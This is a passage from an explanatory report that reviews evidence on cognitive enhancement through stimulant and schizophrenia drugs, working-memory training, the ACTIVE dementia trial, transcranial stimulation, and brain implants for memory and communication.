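If we credit methylphenidate with 3 points and count from the 1930s, the frontier for drugs has moved by about 0.03 points a year. This average overstates recent progress, because the whole gain had arrived by 1954, or in the 1930s if dexamphetamine's central estimate is right. Modafinil improves on both drugs by having a lower risk of abuse, but its effect in rested people is smaller.

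### More effort, worse effort

Most of the pooled tests are simple and last a few minutes. Bowman and colleagues wanted a test closer to a hard problem in everyday life, so they chose the knapsack problem. The player sees 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and has to pick the set worth the most without going over a weight limit. A rule of thumb, taking the items with the best value for their weight first, solves the easy versions, but the hard ones need a systematic search.

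Forty healthy adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. At each session they took a different one of four treatments: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dexamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither they nor the staff knew which. Ninety minutes later they tried eight knapsack problems, twice each.

Across the placebo and drug conditions, people found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs didn't change that significantly. But on the drugs, people packed slightly less valuable knapsacks and worked harder to do it. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones on placebo. They moved items in and out about 6 more times per attempt on methylphenidate than on placebo, and 7 more on dexamphetamine. Modafinil's increases in time and moves were smaller and could have been due to chance.

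The value people gained per move fell on all three drugs, by about as much as if the problems had become one and a half steps harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. The first full knapsack people put together also had less in common with the best one, so their search seems to have become more random. The drugs made people keep going but search less well, and on this task the poorer search cancelled the benefit of the extra effort.

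People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Bowman and colleagues say this can't be regression to the mean, since the order of the drugs was random, but random order doesn't prevent it, because someone who had a lucky placebo session will look worse on any other day. Luck alone, though, should leave the two scores unrelated, and they were negatively correlated (−0.43 for methylphenidate). The cause is either a real effect or an artifact of the statistical model that produced the individual estimates, and 40 people are too few to be sure which.

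The finding that low performers gain and high performers lose fits the inverted U, but another finding fits it badly. People who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dexamphetamine, and vice versa, even though both drugs raise dopamine and norepinephrine and so should help and harm the same people. Either the curve is only part of the explanation or the individual estimates are too noisy to test it.

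Bowman and colleagues also gave everyone standard laboratory tests of reaction time, planning, working memory and inhibition. A drug's effect on a person's scores on those tests did not predict its effect on their knapsack performance. A gain of 0.2 on simple tasks may therefore be very weak evidence that someone on the drug will solve hard problems better.

### The pipeline

Drug companies test cognitive drugs mostly on patients, so the best place to look for new ones is in research on treating illness. Schizophrenia impairs memory, attention and reasoning, and companies have spent heavily on drugs for that impairment. A drug that restored these abilities would be a treatment rather than an enhancement, but it could show which mechanisms are worth trying in healthy people.

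The most advanced recent candidate was iclepertin, from the German company Boehringer Ingelheim. It targets the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor that the brain uses for learning and may be underactive in schizophrenia. The receptor needs glycine as well as glutamate to work properly. Iclepertin blocks the pump that removes glycine, so more of it stays in the gap between cells.

In a 12-week phase 2 trial of iclepertin with 509 schizophrenia patients, the two higher of four doses improved scores on a standard battery of cognitive tests. The drug's developer then ran three identical phase 3 trials across 41 countries, in which 1,835 patients took iclepertin or a placebo for up to 26 weeks. *Emerging non-D2 receptor-based therapies for schizophrenia* reports that in January 2025 these trials missed their main goal, with no significant difference in cognition between the two groups. Testing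 four doses in the first trial had raised the chance that at least one would appear to work by luck, and the probabilities of seeing such results by luck (about 0.01 and 0.03) were low but not tiny. Bitopertin, the drug on which iclepertin was based, had also failed in large trials, for other symptoms of schizophrenia.

Luvadaxistat works on the same receptor by blocking the enzyme that breaks down another of its helper chemicals. In a trial with 256 patients, it missed its main goal, which concerned other symptoms, but cognition improved at 50 mg, though not at higher doses. *Therapeutic potential of D-amino acid oxidase inhibitors for cognitive impairment* describes this as another inverted U. Its developer, Neurocrine Biosciences, announced in 2024 that a second trial had not reproduced the benefit. Khin, Fan and colleagues (2026) have since published that trial in full in *A phase 2 randomized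 controlled trial of luvadaxistat in treatment of adults*.

The more hopeful result comes from xanomeline–trospium, which acts on acetylcholine receptors. Patients with schizophrenia as a whole showed only a trend towards better cognition. The effect size was 0.52 among those whose cognition started at least one standard deviation below that of healthy people, and 0.81 among those at least 1.5 below. *Targeting muscarinic receptors for treating schizophrenia* notes that researchers picked out these groups after the trials, so the figures need confirming. If they hold up, they would be the clearest case yet of a drug that helps most where cognition is most impaired. Such a drug would do little for healthy people. As of 2026 there was still no drug for cognitive impairment in schizophrenia, according to *Pharmacokinetic/pharmacodynamic analysis to characterize the effect of long-term GlyT1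 inhibitor iclepertin exposure*.

### Would evolution have found it first?

Evolution gives a general reason to expect drugs to improve healthy people's thinking only slightly. If a slight change in brain chemistry made people cleverer with no drawback, a mutation could have produced the same change, and its carriers would probably have left more descendants, so everyone would have it by now. Since we don't all have it, the change either doesn't work or has a drawback. People sometimes call this argument Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose raised intelligence doesn't last.

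Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turn the argument into a test. They ask why humans have not already evolved a proposed enhancement, and accept three kinds of answer.

The human body evolved to suit trade-offs that have since changed. Food was scarce, and the brain, at about 2% of the body's mass, uses about 20% of its energy, so a brain that used more could have raised the risk of starvation. Most people in rich countries could now easily eat enough to supply one. The demands on attention have changed too. A hunter-gatherer who shut out everything but the task in hand might not have noticed a predator, but that kind of focus is useful in office work. Bostrom and Sandberg think this makes drugs for concentration, such as methylphenidate, promising candidates for enhancement.

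Evolution favours traits that lead to more descendants, but people want other things too. Mathematical ability might be worth having even if it did nothing for fertility.

**Things evolution could not do.** Evolution cannot produce some useful things, such as a silicon chip. It can also get stuck when every small change is harmful, even if a large one would help. It is also slow. In an example from Bostrom and Sandberg, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Our species has existed for roughly that long, so evolution could easily have missed a weakly useful change.

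Modafinil doesn't pass this test as easily as methylphenidate. If sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions, which nobody fully understands, and a drug that reduces it may cause harms that don't show up the same afternoon. The trade-off is clearer with iclepertin, which blocks a glycine pump in the brain. The same pump sits on the cells that develop into red blood cells, which need glycine to make haemoglobin. Bitopertin, which also blocks the pump, lowered haemoglobin in clinical studies, and the effect seems to be common to drugs of this kind. Evolution could not have reduced the pump's activity throughout the body without affecting the blood.

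The drug record is consistent with the evolutionary argument but does little to confirm it. We would also expect small gains if researchers had tried very few mechanisms, and most of the drugs that healthy people take act on the same two transmitters. The argument's exceptions are also flexible enough to fit almost any outcome, since a drug's success can be explained by a trade-off that has changed, and its failure by evolution having already made any easy improvement. Bostrom and Sandberg offer the test as a way to help choose what to try, alongside clinical trials.

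The argument also doesn't make today's average a ceiling, since some people score far above it without any drug and with no obvious drawback. Their high scores probably don't come from one chemical setting that a pill could copy. Another limit of the argument is that one simple chemical can bring a large gain when the body is short of a nutrient it evolved to rely on, as iodised salt shows.

The argument applies most strongly to ordinary drugs, because most of them raise or lower a signal that the body already regulates, and a mutation could have done the same. It applies much less to electrodes implanted in the brain or to changing thousands of genetic variants at once.

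## Brain training and stimulation through the skull

Brain training works through learning, which the brain evolved to do, so the evolutionary argument against drugs doesn't apply to it. People get much better at whatever they practise, but whether the gains transfer to anything else is in doubt, and psychologists have studied the question since at least 1901. Electric currents, magnetic pulses and ultrasound act more directly on neurons from outside the head, often while the person is doing a task.

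### The claim for working-memory training

The exercise behind the boldest claim is the dual n-back. A player watches a square jump between eight positions on a screen while hearing a series of letters, with a new square and a new letter every three seconds. If n is 2, the player presses one key whenever the square is where it was two steps ago, and another whenever the letter matches the one from two steps ago. The player has to hold the last two squares and letters in mind and replace the oldest pair at every step. The difficulty adjusts to the player's performance. In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training* (Redick, Shipstead and colleagues, 2013), n went up by one after a block with more than 90% accuracy and down by one after a block with less than 70%.

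Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) reported in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* that this exercise raises fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on prior knowledge. Healthy young adults practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while comparison groups did no training. The trained groups improved more on puzzles that involve picking the shape that completes a pattern, and more days of practice brought larger gains.

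According to *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, training explained 7% of the variance in final intelligence scores. For two groups of equal size, that is an effect size of about 0.55, much larger than any in the drug trials. It would equal about 8 IQ points on a full IQ test, but the scores came from one kind of puzzle, which can't stand in for a full test.

It was reasonable to think that training working memory could improve fluid intelligence. People who can hold more in mind tend to reason better, and the two abilities share about half their variance. But Redick and colleagues point out that training might improve only the part of working memory that is unrelated to fluid intelligence.

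The evidence was weaker than the headline suggested. It came from four small pooled experiments, with as few as 7 people in a group. The groups that trained for 8 days took one reasoning test and the other groups took another. The 19-day groups had 20 minutes for the test, while the 12- and 17-day groups had 10 minutes and solved far fewer puzzles. Analyzed separately, only the 17- and 19-day experiments showed a benefit. That could be a dose effect, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tests and time limits.

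The comparison groups were the other weakness. A passive control group only takes the tests, so it controls only for the usual practice effect. People who have spent weeks on a demanding exercise probably expect to do better on the second test and try harder at it. Researchers who use a passive group cannot separate that extra effort from a gain in intelligence.

Small samples added to the problem. With 8 people in each of two groups, the standard error of an effect size is about 0.5, or somewhat less after adjusting for first-test scores, so a control group can easily miss its usual practice gain by chance. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, a null trial from 2017, mentions Redick's observation that control groups' scores fell in several of the successful studies. When that happens, a trained group with only the usual practice gain appears to have become more intelligent.

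### What the replications found

Redick and colleagues gave one group 20 sessions of the dual n-back and another group 20 sessions of a visual search game, in which players had to spot which way an F faced among Es and Ts. Like the n-back, the game got harder as players improved, but earlier work with more than 500 people had found no link between visual search and working memory. A third group did no training. The 73 people in the final analysis took 17 tests of reasoning, working memory, multitasking, knowledge and speed before, halfway through and after the training, with a different version each time. The experimenters did not tell participants that it was a training study.

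Both training groups got better at their own game, and neither showed any positive transfer to the 17 tests. However, dropouts and their replacements left the groups less well matched, and 73 people are too few to rule out a gain of 0.2. The visual search players did no better than the people who did no training. This answers one objection to active control groups, that the placebo game might itself raise intelligence and so hide the benefit of the n-back.

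Other laboratories also found that working memory training did not improve performance on other tests. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compared 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of an attention game and with no training. The players' skill at their own game lasted at least six months, but they did no better than the untrained group on any other test. A 2022 trial, *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects*, also found no benefit over a comparison group that played a version of the exercise that never got harder. It attributes most of the disagreement between studies to the type of control group.

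Pooled results support this, though not perfectly. *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory: a meta-analysis* (Au, Sheehan and colleagues, 2014), written by a group that included two researchers from the original 2008 team, found an effect size of 0.44 (roughly 6.6 IQ points) against untreated groups, but only 0.06 (less than 1 point) against groups that did some other activity. An analysis by Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues put the two effect sizes at 0.26 and 0.15.

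If expectation explained that whole difference, active control groups should improve more than passive ones within the same trial. In the 2017 trial, both kinds of control group did equally well, and neither improved more than practice on the tests would produce. So part of the gap between the pooled figures may come from other weaknesses in the studies that had no active control group.

Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, combined 14 meta-analyses covering 21,968 participants and several kinds of training, including working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess. The average effect on abilities only loosely related to the training was 0.12 before corrections, and 0.00 once they counted only active control groups and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Training did improve performance on closely related tasks.

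Many researchers object to lumping programmes together like this, and 48 of them argued in one article that each programme is different and needs its own assessment. Gobet and Sala tested that claim and found that chance alone could account for the differences between types of training. Their evidence is thin for some types, such as chess, where the corrected figure rests on three samples, but it is strong for working-memory training in adults, where it rests on 27. None of these results meets the standard for a verified gain, so working-memory training has added nothing to the frontier.

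### ACTIVE and dementia

The largest test of training in older people is ACTIVE (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly). In 1998 and 1999 its researchers recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over in six American cities and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group learned memory strategies, one practised reasoning about patterned series, and one did speed training, finding things on a screen and dividing attention between tasks at ever shorter exposures. The fourth group received no training. Training took up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned some of the people who finished at least eight sessions to receive booster sessions about one and three years later.

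Immediately after training in the ACTIVE trial, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved on the ability they had practised. The speed and reasoning gains were still present ten years later, and few enhancement techniques have shown any effect that lasts that long. However, Gobet and Sala found no compelling evidence that the gains spread to other cognitive tests or everyday skills. The trial's researchers report that trained participants described less difficulty with daily activities after ten years.

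*A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* cites a ten-year analysis that found, surprisingly, a 29% lower risk of dementia in the speed group. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly people in two groups get a diagnosis, had a confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.998, only just below the value of 1 that means no difference. The analysis defined dementia partly by test performance, so practice on similar tasks might have helped trained people avoid the label.

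*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using diagnoses in claims to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people. It followed 2,021 of the participants from 1999 to 2019.

| Group | Diagnosed with dementia | Hazard ratio against no training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% | 1 (reference) |
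| Memory training, everyone | 44.8% | 0.85 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| Reasoning training, everyone | 44.4% | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) |
| Speed training, everyone | 43.6% | 0.87 (0.72 to 1.05) |
| Speed training, eligible, no boosters | 45.8% | 1.01 (0.81 to 1.27) |
| Speed training with boosters | 39.8% | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |

The last row shows the positive result, which Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026) reported as a benefit of speed training with follow-up sessions. But speed training as a whole did no better than memory or reasoning training, and none of the three differed significantly from no training.

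There are reasons to doubt the booster result. People who turn up for eight or more sessions may be healthier or better organised than the average person in the untrained group. Comparing people who did and didn't get boosters is fairer, because all of them had finished the initial training, but the hazard ratio is then 0.81, with an interval that reaches 1.00. The study's preregistration, its public statement of the planned analysis, also left out the boosters. Coe and colleagues say this was an oversight, since boosters had been part of the trial's design from the start. One of them owns stock in Posit Science, the company that sells the speed training.

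However, people who finished the speed training but got no boosters had the same risk as the untrained group. If reliable people simply got less dementia, this group's risk should have been lower too. The dose response is still odd, since ten sessions made no difference and up to eight more cut the risk by a quarter. The result is worth another trial, and even an effect half as large could reasonably matter to a health service.

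The lower rate of dementia diagnosis provides very little evidence about intelligence. Training could have slowed the disease or helped people cope with it for longer. Either would be prevention, like removing lead. Coe and colleagues did not test whether speed training made anyone better at reasoning, and the average participant was almost 74 when the trial began, so the finding can't be assumed to apply to healthy 25-year-olds.

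### What currents, magnetic pulses and ultrasound do to neurons

A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane rises past a threshold. Techniques for stimulating the brain from outside the skull differ mainly in whether they can push a neuron past that threshold or only make it slightly more or less likely to fire.

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes one or two milliamps between electrodes on the scalp. Skin and bone divert much of the current. The current that reaches the brain shifts a neuron's voltage by less than a millivolt, far too little to make a resting cell fire. A cell already close to its threshold becomes slightly more or less likely to fire, depending on which way the current runs along it. Researchers often combine the current with practice, hoping the extra firing will strengthen the connections the person is using.

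Alternating current changes direction many times a second, often at the frequency of one of the brain's own rhythms. Each cycle nudges neurons towards the threshold and away again. This mainly affects the timing of their firing, which tends to fall into step with the current. A related method, random noise stimulation, uses a current that fluctuates unpredictably. One theory is that a little noise helps weak signals cross the threshold, while too much masks them.

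Magnetic stimulation is much stronger. A coil held against the head carries a brief, intense current. Its magnetic field passes through bone almost undiminished and sets up an electric current in the brain tissue below, which can make neurons fire. A single pulse over the thumb area of the motor cortex makes the thumb twitch. Long trains of pulses can raise or lower the excitability of the area for a while afterwards, depending on their rate. The field weakens quickly with distance, so an ordinary coil reaches only the outer few centimetres of the brain.

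Focused ultrasound can target deeper brain structures that the other methods cannot single out. A curved source sends sound waves through the skull to meet at a spot a few millimetres across. At low intensity, the pressure probably opens channels in the cell membrane that respond to mechanical force, though this method's mechanism is the least settled of the four.

Electrodes on the scalp also stimulate nerves in the skin. One of these, the trigeminal nerve, can influence the brain's noradrenaline (norepinephrine) system, which is closely linked to sustained attention. An effect attributed to stimulating the cortex could therefore come from stimulating this nerve. In *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention*, Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they can't rule this out in their own experiment.

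### Uneven results, quick tests

Results with electrical stimulation have been inconsistent. Cohen Kadosh and colleagues attribute much of this to researchers using the same settings for everyone, even though people's skulls and starting abilities differ. *Personalized strategies of neurostimulation*, a 2024 review, also presents individual settings as the answer to variable outcomes.

The variation may be less meaningful than that. Gobet and Sala describe a textbook example of 30 studies that a computer generated from a single true correlation of 0.33, with about 40 people per study. By chance, the correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and 19 were significant. Readers find patterns in the table, such as stronger effects in large organisations, but these are also due to chance. Stimulation experiments are often about that size. Before anyone tailors settings to individuals, it would help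 to know whether the same person responds the same way twice.

The technique's one great advantage is that it is quick to test. Researchers can change the dose by changing a number on a screen, and any immediate effect shows up in the same session. Sessions in the 2025 experiment lasted about an hour and a half, including 20 minutes of stimulation. In the brain-training studies, Redick's volunteers needed about six weeks to finish 20 sessions, and the dementia result from ACTIVE took two decades. A single dose of a drug also acts within hours, but researchers have to wait for it to wear off before trying another (Bowman's team left at least a week), and a new compound needs years of chemistry and safety work before it can be tested in people.

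A trial needs just as many people when its sessions are short. If each person tries both real and sham stimulation, and the true benefit is 0.2 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two sessions, researchers would need about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. With enough headsets, they could test everyone in a week, but finding out whether a gain lasts six months would still take six months.

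### Settings chosen by an algorithm

Roi Cohen Kadosh's group at the University of Surrey tried to make use of that speed. They sent each volunteer a tablet and a cap that held one electrode over each side of the prefrontal cortex. Volunteers measured their own heads, then did a dull air traffic control task developed for the US Air Force. They had to press a button for every safe flight pattern and not to press it for the one in nine that would end in a collision. In each later session they did the task for 20 minutes without stimulation and 20 minutes with random noise stimulation. The score was their ability to tell safe patterns from dangerous ones during stimulation, divided by the same measure at baseline.

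The algorithm had a single number to choose, the strength of the current, from 0.1 to 1.6 milliamps. It used a method called Bayesian optimisation:

1. For the first 72 sessions, it picked the current at random.
2. From the results, it estimated how improvement depended on current, starting ability and head size, with a margin of uncertainty around each estimate.
3. For the next person, it gave each possible current a score equal to the predicted improvement plus a bonus for uncertainty, and chose the highest. The bonus meant that it still tried currents with little data behind them.
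4. After the session, it added the result and estimated again.

It repeated the last two steps for 218 sessions, bringing the total to 290 sessions from 103 people. The results formed an upside-down U, like the one for stimulant drugs. Moderate currents helped, very weak or strong ones could do harm, and larger heads needed more current. In a computer simulation, the method beat both random choice and an optimiser that ignored individual differences, although its lead shrank as the simulated data got noisier. The method is ordinary statistics, run on a rented computer with two processors, and is a long way from advanced AI.

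A second experiment tested the algorithm on 37 new volunteers aged 18 to 35. On different days, and without knowing which was which, they received the current the algorithm chose, a standard 1.5 milliamps, and a sham that faded out after a minute. Across all volunteers, results did not differ significantly between the three conditions (p = 0.77).

Cohen Kadosh and colleagues then split the volunteers at the median of their starting scores. The lower half did better with the algorithm's settings than in the other two conditions (p = 0.015), a result that survived correction for multiple comparisons. The upper half showed no effect. With the algorithm's settings, low scorers improved by about 8.6 percentage points more than high scorers. Under sham, low scorers did about 8.5 points worse than high scorers, so some of the apparent benefit may come from stimulation keeping weaker performers from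 flagging in the second half of a boring session.

An earlier laboratory study had also found larger gains in low scorers, so the split was not arbitrary. But an effect in one half of the participants and none overall is weak evidence, especially in a sample this small. The comparison between low and high scorers under the algorithm's settings included only 23 people. The researchers had also excluded 27% of sessions because people's baseline scores varied too much. These people tended to be poor performers, so the experiment left out many of those who, according to its own findings, had the most to gain.

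Even if the gain is real, it was in one attention task, measured while the current was on. The researchers did not give the volunteers unpractised tests or check whether the benefit lasted until the next day. The group's next experiment with the method, reported in *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination* (Ciobotaru, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), aimed instead to help British teachers stop dwelling on work, using 319 personalised home sessions with alternating current.

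## Brain implants: memory stimulation and computer interfaces

Stimulation through the skull is limited by how much current gets past skin and bone. An electrode inside the brain can deliver current to a chosen spot and also record nearby cells. But implanting one requires surgery, which is hard to justify for an experiment on a healthy person, so nearly all the evidence on improving memory with implants comes from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail to control their seizures, surgeons may place electrodes in the brain for several days to find where the seizures start. Doctors choose the locations for medical reasons, and some patients volunteer for memory tests while in hospital.

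### A 64% gain that became a loss

In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues stimulated the entorhinal region of seven epilepsy patients. This region feeds information to the hippocampus, which forms new memories. The patients' memory for places in a virtual landscape improved by 64%.

In *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*, Jacobs, Miller and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat the result with 49 patients. In one task, patients steered through a virtual space to an object and later had to find the same place without the object there. In another, they studied lists of words. The researchers applied 50 pulses a second for about five seconds while patients were learning, but not during recall. Memory got worse by an average of 9% with entorhinal stimulation and 8% with hippocampal stimulation, and no patient improved significantly.

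Neuroscience News' *Deep Brain Stimulation May Not Boost Memory* gives two reasons to trust the later result more. Jacobs's patients did eight times as many memory tests per session, and in the 2012 study the objects stayed visible during recall, so a patient could find one by luck. *Neuroprosthetics*, a 2023 review, says the exact position of the electrodes probably explains the difference. Position does seem to matter, since *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists three studies in which stimulating the hippocampus impaired memory, and three in which stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to it, improved memory. The kind of current may matter too. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (2017), Titiz, Hill and colleagues gave 13 patients weak bursts of current through electrodes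 a tenth of a millimetre wide, and the patients' memory for people's faces improved.

### Stimulating only when memory is about to fail

All those experiments were open-loop, meaning that the timing of the current did not depend on what the brain was doing. A closed-loop system records the brain and stimulates only in response to a particular state. Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018), in *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, built one for 25 epilepsy patients. It worked like this:

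1. **Record.** The patient studied 12 nouns one at a time, did some arithmetic to prevent rehearsal, then recalled as many nouns as possible. Each patient did at least three sessions without stimulation.
2. **Learn the pattern.** For each word, a computer measured the strength of brain activity at frequencies from 3 to 180 cycles a second at every electrode. It then fitted a statistical model that turned those measurements into a probability that the patient would later recall the word.
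3. **Predict a lapse.** In a new session, the computer calculated that probability while each word was on the screen.
4. **Stimulate.** If the probability was below 0.5, the system passed a current between two neighbouring electrodes for half a second.
5. **Compare.** On other lists, the computer made the same predictions but delivered no current.

The model predicted recall only modestly better than chance. Given one word a patient later recalled and one they forgot, it ranked them correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the chance of recalling a word by 15%. These patients normally recalled about 26% of the words, so the gain was roughly 4 more words in every 100. Stimulating other areas produced a small drop in recall that could have been due to chance.

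A coding mistake later provided a better control. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023) covered 47 patients who received stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex, 14 of whom had also taken part in the earlier work. The researchers had mislabelled the training data for 13 of the 47, so the system stimulated them at effectively random moments. Recall rose by 10.4% in the closed-loop group and fell by 3.4% in the random group, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it is not strong evidence that timing matters. Stimulation near the white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, raised recall by 28%, while stimulation further away had almost no effect.

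*Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on 50 patients, reports a similar pattern, with a gain of 12.4% from closed-loop timing and about zero from random timing. Patients with poor memories, who normally recalled less than about 30% of the words, improved by 21.5%, while the rest improved by a statistically insignificant 2.8%. Some patients may have scored low at baseline by chance, which could explain part of this difference, as in the drug trials. But the same difference should then have appeared with random stimulation, and it did not.

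### Writing a pattern into the hippocampus

A group at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California built a more ambitious system, which tries to supply the signal the hippocampus should be producing rather than detect lapses. In the hippocampus, an area called CA3 sends signals to another called CA1. Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, recorded both areas while patients did a picture-matching task, and used the trials with correct answers to build a model that predicts CA1's firing from CA3's. In a later session, they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at a new picture.

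*Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center, 2018) reports that eight patients improved their short-term memory performance by 37% and their recognition of pictures seen up to 75 minutes earlier by 35%.

The group's later results are weaker. In *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022) tested 24 of 25 patients with stimulation and concluded that it helped people with a past brain injury more than people without one, but their combined figures do not show this. Patients with no head injury went from 70.6% correct to 81.1%, a relative gain of 14.8%, compared with 14.1% for patients with a serious injury. The researchers also left out pictures of buildings, because one version of the stimulation always made memory for those worse. Their reason was that the category was badly defined,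 but dropping the failures after seeing them makes the remaining result look better.

In *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) gave 14 patients fixed patterns of stimulation, each meant to strengthen memory for one category of picture, such as animals or tools. Memory changed significantly in 22.4% of patient-category combinations, and improvements outnumbered impairments by almost two to one. Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

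| Study | Patients | Stimulation | Change in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suthana and colleagues, 2012 | 7 | Open-loop, entorhinal | +64% |
| Jacobs and colleagues, 2016 | 49 | Open-loop, entorhinal or hippocampus | −9% or −8% |
| Hampson and colleagues, 2018 | 8 | Modelled pattern, hippocampus | +37% short-term, +35% later |
| Ezzyat and colleagues, 2018 | 25 | Closed-loop, lateral temporal | +15% |
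| Roeder and colleagues, 2022 | 24 | Modelled pattern, hippocampus | +14% to +16% |
| Ezzyat and colleagues, 2023 | 47 | Closed-loop, lateral temporal | +10.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 50 | Closed-loop, lateral temporal | +12.4% |

The gains tend to shrink as the studies grow, as happens when small studies get attention because of lucky results. The remaining gain is 10 to 15% on one kind of memory test, and it has not yet been reproduced by several independent groups. The 2018, 2023 and 2026 closed-loop papers share authors, as do the Wake Forest papers. The percentages are also relative to small baselines, so a patient who recalls one word in 12 without stimulation and two with it has improved by 100%.

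None of these results is a verified gain in the sense used here. No one in the studies was healthy, and the patients were taking anti-seizure drugs. The researchers measured memory within minutes or hours, on the kind of task they had tuned the stimulation for. If the benefit goes mainly to people with poor memories, as it may with stimulant drugs, implants would be a treatment rather than an enhancement. According to Stanford Medicine (2023), deep brain stimulation restored some of the abilities that five people had lost to brain injuries years before, which is also best described as treatment. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a May 2026 review, calls memory implants "still largely exploratory".

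### Reading movement and speech

Most implant companies are working on reading the brain. When someone tries to move a paralysed hand, cells in the motor cortex still fire in a pattern that depends on the intended movement. A computer counts the signals at each electrode many times a second while the person tries to follow a moving target, and works out how each electrode's count relates to the target's direction and speed. It can then infer the intended movement from new counts and move a cursor to match. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), Elon Musk's implant company Neuralink says its participants start by trying to move a hand and stop thinking about the hand after a few minutes.

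Speech decoding uses signals from the brain areas that control the lips, tongue and larynx. As the person tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates which speech sound they are attempting at each moment. A language model then picks the most plausible sequence of words. Because the language model is trained on English text, some of the system's performance comes from that training rather than from the brain signal.

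Researchers score cursor control in bits per second. The person selects squares on a grid of N squares, and

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

A person who makes 50 correct selections and 2 wrong ones in a minute, choosing from 36 squares, communicates at 5.13 × 48 ÷ 60, or 4.1 bits per second. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one because, in practice, the person would have to undo it.

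Much of the academic record comes from BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals that has been implanting electrodes in paralysed people since 2004.

| Year | Group | Task | Best reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | BrainGate | Cursor on a grid | 3.7 bits per second; about 8 words a minute when typing |
| 2021 | BrainGate | Imagined handwriting | 90 characters (18 words) a minute |
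| 2023 | BrainGate, at Stanford | Attempted speech | 62 words a minute, about 1 word in 4 wrong |
| 2023 | University of California, San Francisco | Attempted speech | 78 words a minute, about 1 word in 4 wrong |
| 2024 | BrainGate, at UC Davis | Attempted speech | 32 words a minute, about 1 word in 40 wrong |
| 2026 | Neuralink | Cursor on a grid | Over 10 bits per second |
| 2026 | Neuralink | Imagined finger movements | Up to 40 words a minute |

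The Neuralink figures come from the company itself, which published them in January 2026. By those figures, cursor control was less than three times as fast as in 2017, after about eight years. The 2024 speech system was slower than the earlier one but was the real advance, because the earlier one got one word in four wrong, which made it hard to use. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

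According to Neuralink's figures, several of its participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range healthy people manage with a mouse. This is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move, but it would give a healthy person roughly what a mouse already does.

Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had 21 participants, and by November it had more than 30. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start a pivotal trial in people with ALS, a disease that causes gradual paralysis (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Companies use pivotal trials to apply for permission to sell a device. Neuralink had not said how many people the trial would include or how long it would run, and the implant itself still has no approval (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips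 in Human Brain*).

Other companies have fewer participants. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel. This avoids opening the skull, but the device picks up a coarser signal, good for simple commands such as clicks. Ten people received the device in Synchron's first trials. Paradromics said in late 2025 that the FDA had cleared its first long-term trial, which aims to restore speech.

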